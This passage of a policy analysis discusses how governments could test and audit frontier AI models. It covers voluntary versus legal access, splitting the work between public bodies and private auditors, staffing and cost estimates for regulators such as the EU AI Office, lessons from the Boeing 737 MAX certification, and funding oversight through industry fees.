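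The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. On 7 September 2026 the government published an update on its AI work that listed no bill to do this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The committee was concerned with threats to human rights in general, so its proposal goes well beyond testing frontier models. A single regulator would make clear who was responsible, but a body that also handled discrimination and privacy might have little time for testing models' hacking skills. A narrower bill granting a right of access to frontier models would be quicker to write. The government doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

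### Agreement or statute

A large advantage of voluntary access is that it already works. Government testers in both countries have examined unreleased models for years, while the first Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. An institute and a developer can agree on a test for a new danger within weeks, but a legislature might need years to add that test to a law, and by then the models would have changed.

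Engineers may also talk more freely to testers who can't fine their employer, and mention a strange result that no formal request would have covered. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. This can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes.

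The argument has limits, because a developer can also do the minimum under a voluntary agreement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A government institute faces the same pressure if it needs the developer's permission for its next test.

The main weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can withhold it when the evidence matters most. Suppose a developer builds ten models and its own tests suggest that one is dangerous. If it invites the institute to test only the other nine, the institute could test them well and find nothing seriously wrong, which would make the developer look safer than it is. A legal right to test any of the ten would prevent this, even if officials rarely used it.

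Under a statute, developers could still share models voluntarily, and a regulator could reserve its legal powers for cases where they refused or the evidence was inconsistent. Developers would probably cooperate more readily if refusing only delayed the examination. But they might also become more guarded if they feared that anything they volunteered could lead to a fine.

American aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally can't use those reports to punish the people who file them, and it often waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A frontier AI law could similarly protect developers that volunteer bad test results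 and punish those that hide them or refuse to let officials look.

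## How to divide the work, and the staff and money it takes

A regulator with the right to test any frontier model must decide which tests its own staff should run and which it can leave to private firms. That decision largely determines how many people the regulator needs.

### A study of nine industries

Merlin Stein, who co-wrote *Safe before sale*, worked with another group of researchers a year later on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how public bodies and private auditors share the work in nine areas. Eight are American: credit ratings, the auditing of company accounts, the certification of aircraft, medical software and radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

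They scored each area from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using whatever public data came closest:

- how uncertain the risks are, judged by the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft;
- how badly the product could hurt outsiders, judged by Britain's National Risk Register;
- how hard it is to verify a company's claims, judged by how invasive the tests are;
- how sensitive the evidence is, judged by official secrecy rules;
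- how few companies dominate the market;
- how specialised the auditors' skills are, judged by salaries;
- how much attention the public pays, judged by Google News results.

The researchers group the first four factors under the term "criticality". Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average across all the factors, at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43. Accounting and radio devices tied for last at 1.43. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, helps write the tests for a new aircraft, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only those firms.

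Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure with three steps:

1. Criticality. If a product could badly hurt outsiders, if nobody understands the risks well, or if the evidence is secret or hard to verify, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor.
2. Efficiency. Otherwise, the work should go to whoever has the staff, skills and access, or can acquire them most easily. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
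3. Suitable auditor. The regulator picks the kind of auditor that fits the first two answers: its own staff, a firm it appoints, a firm the company chooses, or the company itself.

The table shows the result for frontier AI. The researchers consulted 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits, then estimated what a thorough check of one model would soon require. The last column gives these estimates.

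| Check | Who should do it | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, with grey-box or white-box access | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | 10 to 100 for a month |
| Security audits, except the most sensitive | Private firms under public supervision | 2 to 5 for a month |
| Governance audits, such as a check of quality management | Private firms under public supervision | 1 to 3 for two to eight weeks |
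| Standard benchmarks with black-box access | Private firms under public supervision | 1 to 3 for a week |

Under this division of labour, the public body keeps the work that takes the most people. Handing standard benchmarks to a private firm would save it only a few weeks of staff time per model, so a small institute still wouldn't be enough.

#### What the study can't settle

The study describes who audits what in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work. The researchers assume that a system works when the auditor suits the industry's risks, which is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

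They also couldn't say how critical frontier AI is. Its average score could be anywhere from 1.7, a little above credit ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. A reader who thinks frontier models pose little danger could follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private firms.

Some of the measurements are also crude. AI's evidence is scored "low" for sensitivity because few laws restricted who could see it in 2024. The score reflects how little regulation existed and ignores how much harm a leaked cyberattack could do.

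The proposed division makes sense even without the scores. A test that tries to produce a working attack on a power grid creates something dangerous, and officials may need classified information to judge the result. Checking whether the right committee approved a release involves no such danger and no classified information. But a governance auditor can confirm the approval without noticing that the committee relied on a wrong test result. Somebody has to compare the test results with the governance evidence, which is a good reason for the public body to see the private auditors' working papers.

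### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors do the sensitive model tests too. They doubt that governments alone can supply enough expertise and staff or adapt fast enough. Private organisations could form a consortium so that biologists and computer security specialists work on the same audit, and an accreditation programme could certify each organisation for particular subjects. Governments would create demand for audits by requiring them for the models they buy. They would also decide whether insurers may exclude harm from AI, and require government suppliers to carry explicit cover for it, which would give insurers a reason to want good audits.

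The argument about hiring is strong because a private firm can match a rival's salary offer within days, while a ministry may need its pay rules changed. The weakness is that companies tend to get lenient auditors when they choose and pay them, as happened in Gujarat and New York.

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by choosing and paying private experts itself. Stein and colleagues include these publicly appointed auditors in their scheme and suggest keeping a pool of accredited specialists under standing contracts, so that a new test doesn't have to wait for a tender. They warn that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries also sell consulting, which brings back the conflict of interest. The regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to judge bids and notice when a contractor has done a test badly.

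According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in medicine, aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned from years of access to companies' evidence, wrote more standardised guidelines, and then let private auditors do more. This suggests that governments should start by running the difficult tests themselves and hand each one to private auditors when it becomes routine. If governments began with private auditors, officials might never learn enough to supervise them.

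### How many people

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need. They counted the officials who audit each American industry they examined, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Area | Officials who audit | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
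| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people to audit frontier AI. They call the estimates rough, and two of the figures show why. The nuclear figure is based on 36 officials and a market of about $360 million. Those inputs should give 2,500 people, which is above the range in the table. The accounting figure counts only two officials, who help appoint the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approve its budget. It leaves out the board's inspectors, although the board costs about $400 million a year. Supervising private auditors therefore takes far more people than the table suggests.

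Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of testing needed. If the industry grew to $100 billion, the same method would require four times as many officials, even if developers released no more models.

#### Counting the tests instead

The main text of the study assumes that a sensitive test could take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Suppose five developers each have a new model, and a regulator wants to test each one for four threats: cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. If it ran all the tests at once, it would need

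5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people

Spreading the tests over the year would greatly reduce this. If each of the five developers releases a major model every 110 days, together they release between 16 and 17 a year, which means about 66 tests. Each test takes twelve people a month, or one person-year, so 66 people could just about manage if the models arrived at regular intervals. They probably wouldn't arrive so evenly, because developers often release models close together to compete.

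Team size affects the total even more. At the upper estimate of 100 people per test, running all the tests at once would take 2,000 people. These totals exclude the lawyers, managers and investigators a regulator needs, and the people who design new tests when the old ones go out of date.

Most of the staff would have to be technical. Stein and colleagues estimate, partly from the agency's job listings, that more than 70% of the people in the FDA's audit teams are technical specialists. They also reproduce a comparison of how agencies divide their staff between monitoring companies and legal work. Of the employees who do either, 98% monitor companies at the FDA, compared with 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. This helps explain why the FTC can investigate a developer's promises but couldn't easily repeat the developer's tests.

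#### What they would cost

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2023 that an AI regulator should have funding comparable to regulators of aviation or nuclear power. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority then had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. That is roughly £130,000 to £140,000 per employee. At that rate, 240 people would cost £31 million to £34 million a year. AI specialists might cost twice as much, and computing would be extra.

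The institute added that an EU agency would need far more, because the EU has over six times Britain's population. Six times the nuclear regulator's staff would be 4,200 people. Scaling by population seems wrong here. A nuclear regulator has more work when a country has more reactors, but a larger population doesn't give an AI regulator more frontier models to test, and each model needs the same tests whether 70 million people can use it or 450 million. The EU's size does give it more money for testing.

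### The staff regulators have now

A3, the European Commission's unit for the most capable models, is one of six units in its AI Office. It has 36 people according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. New recruits in that number would roughly double the unit, but the figure is so close to the unit's current size that AP may have been describing the existing team.

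With twelve people per test, a unit of 36 could examine three threats at once if its staff had no other work. But the AI Office also has to read the answers to the information requests it sent to more than 30 companies in August.

The whole AI Office has about 145 employees, but the strongest models alone will probably require more than 150, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. A staff of 160 would be enough for the tests in the example above if they arrived steadily, but not if they all arrived at once. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

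Money is only part of the difficulty. Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the director of the AI Office also ran it. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, is an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal. The Commission can hire outside help, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for technical AI safety work.

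Britain's AI Security Institute is in a better position, although it has no legal powers. In 2025 its recruitment material listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to the government's £1.5 billion computing programme. It offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. In the United States, Congress gave the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million in 2024. Most federal salaries couldn't exceed $195,200 in 2025.

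Stein and colleagues found average American salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep learning engineers in 2024, compared with $113,000 to $128,000 for aircraft engineers. Leading developers pay much more than the average and also offer company shares. A public institute can attract some excellent people with interesting work and a chance to protect the public, but others cannot afford to accept lower pay.

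Independent evaluators also have limited resources. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together philanthropic donors. Its Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, more than an American official at the federal pay limit earns in two years.

The developers have far more money. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Even the sum that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest in embedded evaluation comes to at least $200 million a year, more than twice the British institute's budget in 2025.

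A regulator needs enough computing power to probe a model as hard as a determined attacker would, but it doesn't need to match a developer's whole budget, because it isn't building models. A law could require developers to provide the computing power for official tests at their own expense. This would cost them little compared with training a model, and would help a small institute more than a modest increase in its staff.

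### What happened at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The FAA certified the plane but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. There were about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had roughly 45 people. The agency kept more of the work at first, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

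Delegation was an understandable choice. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying had become much safer. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

During development, Boeing increased how far the MCAS software could move the plane's horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't send the FAA a revised safety assessment. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

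Two Boeing pilots also misled FAA officials about MCAS, as the company admitted in 2021 when it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

A larger FAA team would have had a better chance of noticing that the software FAA pilots were flying no longer matched the safety assessment on file, though it might not have exposed the deception. The agency was short of staff, so it also relied more on Boeing to decide which changes were important enough to report.

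The case shows a limitation of the nine-industry study, which ranks aviation second for the involvement of public bodies. The FAA officially took part in every stage of an audit, but the manufacturer's employees did much of the work. Counting official responsibilities therefore made oversight look stronger than it was.

An AI regulator could end up in the same arrangement without formally delegating anything. If a unit of 36 people receives a thousand-page report the week before a release, it may have to accept the developer's judgement about which results matter. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve Boeing's designated employees individually, and to review important assumptions behind new safety-critical features itself before delegating them. This resembles the division Stein and colleagues propose, in which others can do the routine checks and officials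 examine whatever is new and dangerous.

### Charging developers for oversight

Stein and Dunlop want AI developers to pay for most of their own regulation through compulsory fees, with public money covering the rest. Britain already charges the aviation and nuclear industries for most of the cost of regulating them.

If regulating five developers cost £65 million a year, each would pay an average of £13 million in fees. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Fees would also make the budget less dependent on legislators, who may lose interest in AI safety or want to punish an agency for an unwelcome finding.

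The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no similar fee. The platform fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This flaw would matter even more for AI, because developers can lose billions while building very capable models. A fee for them should depend on revenue or on the computing used for training.

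#### Whether fees make a regulator lenient

A compulsory fee differs from payment to a private auditor because the company can't take its business elsewhere. That difference is lost when companies can choose their regulator, as some American lenders could. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings banks and depended on their fees, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007.

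Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the office had done little to make the bank correct them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since other regulators also missed problems before the financial crisis. But a regulator of five equally large AI developers would get 20% of its fees from each, a larger share than the office got from Washington Mutual. The fees should therefore go into a general fund, and the regulator's budget shouldn't fall when a developer leaves the market or delays a model.

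The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and fees now provide nearly half of its budget. Companies can't choose another American drug regulator, but they negotiate with the FDA over what the fees pay for, including deadlines for its decisions. Reviews became much faster once the agency could hire more staff.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Berndt and colleagues (2005) found no significant increase in the share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later study.

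If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the danger comes more from deadlines than from fees. An official facing a deadline may approve a drug she would have questioned with more time. AI developers should therefore pay for oversight without being able to negotiate how long it takes. A yearly charge would also be better than a charge for each model, because a per-model charge would give the regulator income from each release and tempt developers to describe new models as updates.

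#### Borrowing experts from industry

Regulators can also become too sympathetic to an industry because they need its experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The agency regularly waived its rule against such members participating because it needed their knowledge. It also hired the consulting firm McKinsey for advice on opioids while drug companies were paying the firm to help them sell opioids.

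Conflicts of interest don't always change a decision. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and recalculated the votes without the members who had conflicts. The votes would mostly have been less favourable to the drug under review, but no overall result would have changed.

Pham-Kanter (2014) examined votes over 15 years and found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review supported it 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This may be because they cared less about pleasing any one company, or because they were the most sought-after experts, but the study can't separate these explanations.

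An AI regulator has to rely on people with industry experience, because few others know how to test a frontier model. It could bar an expert from decisions about a developer she recently worked for but let her examine that developer's competitors. The drug votes are also a reason to let embedded evaluators work at two developers at once, because the ties associated with favourable votes at the FDA were ties to a single company.
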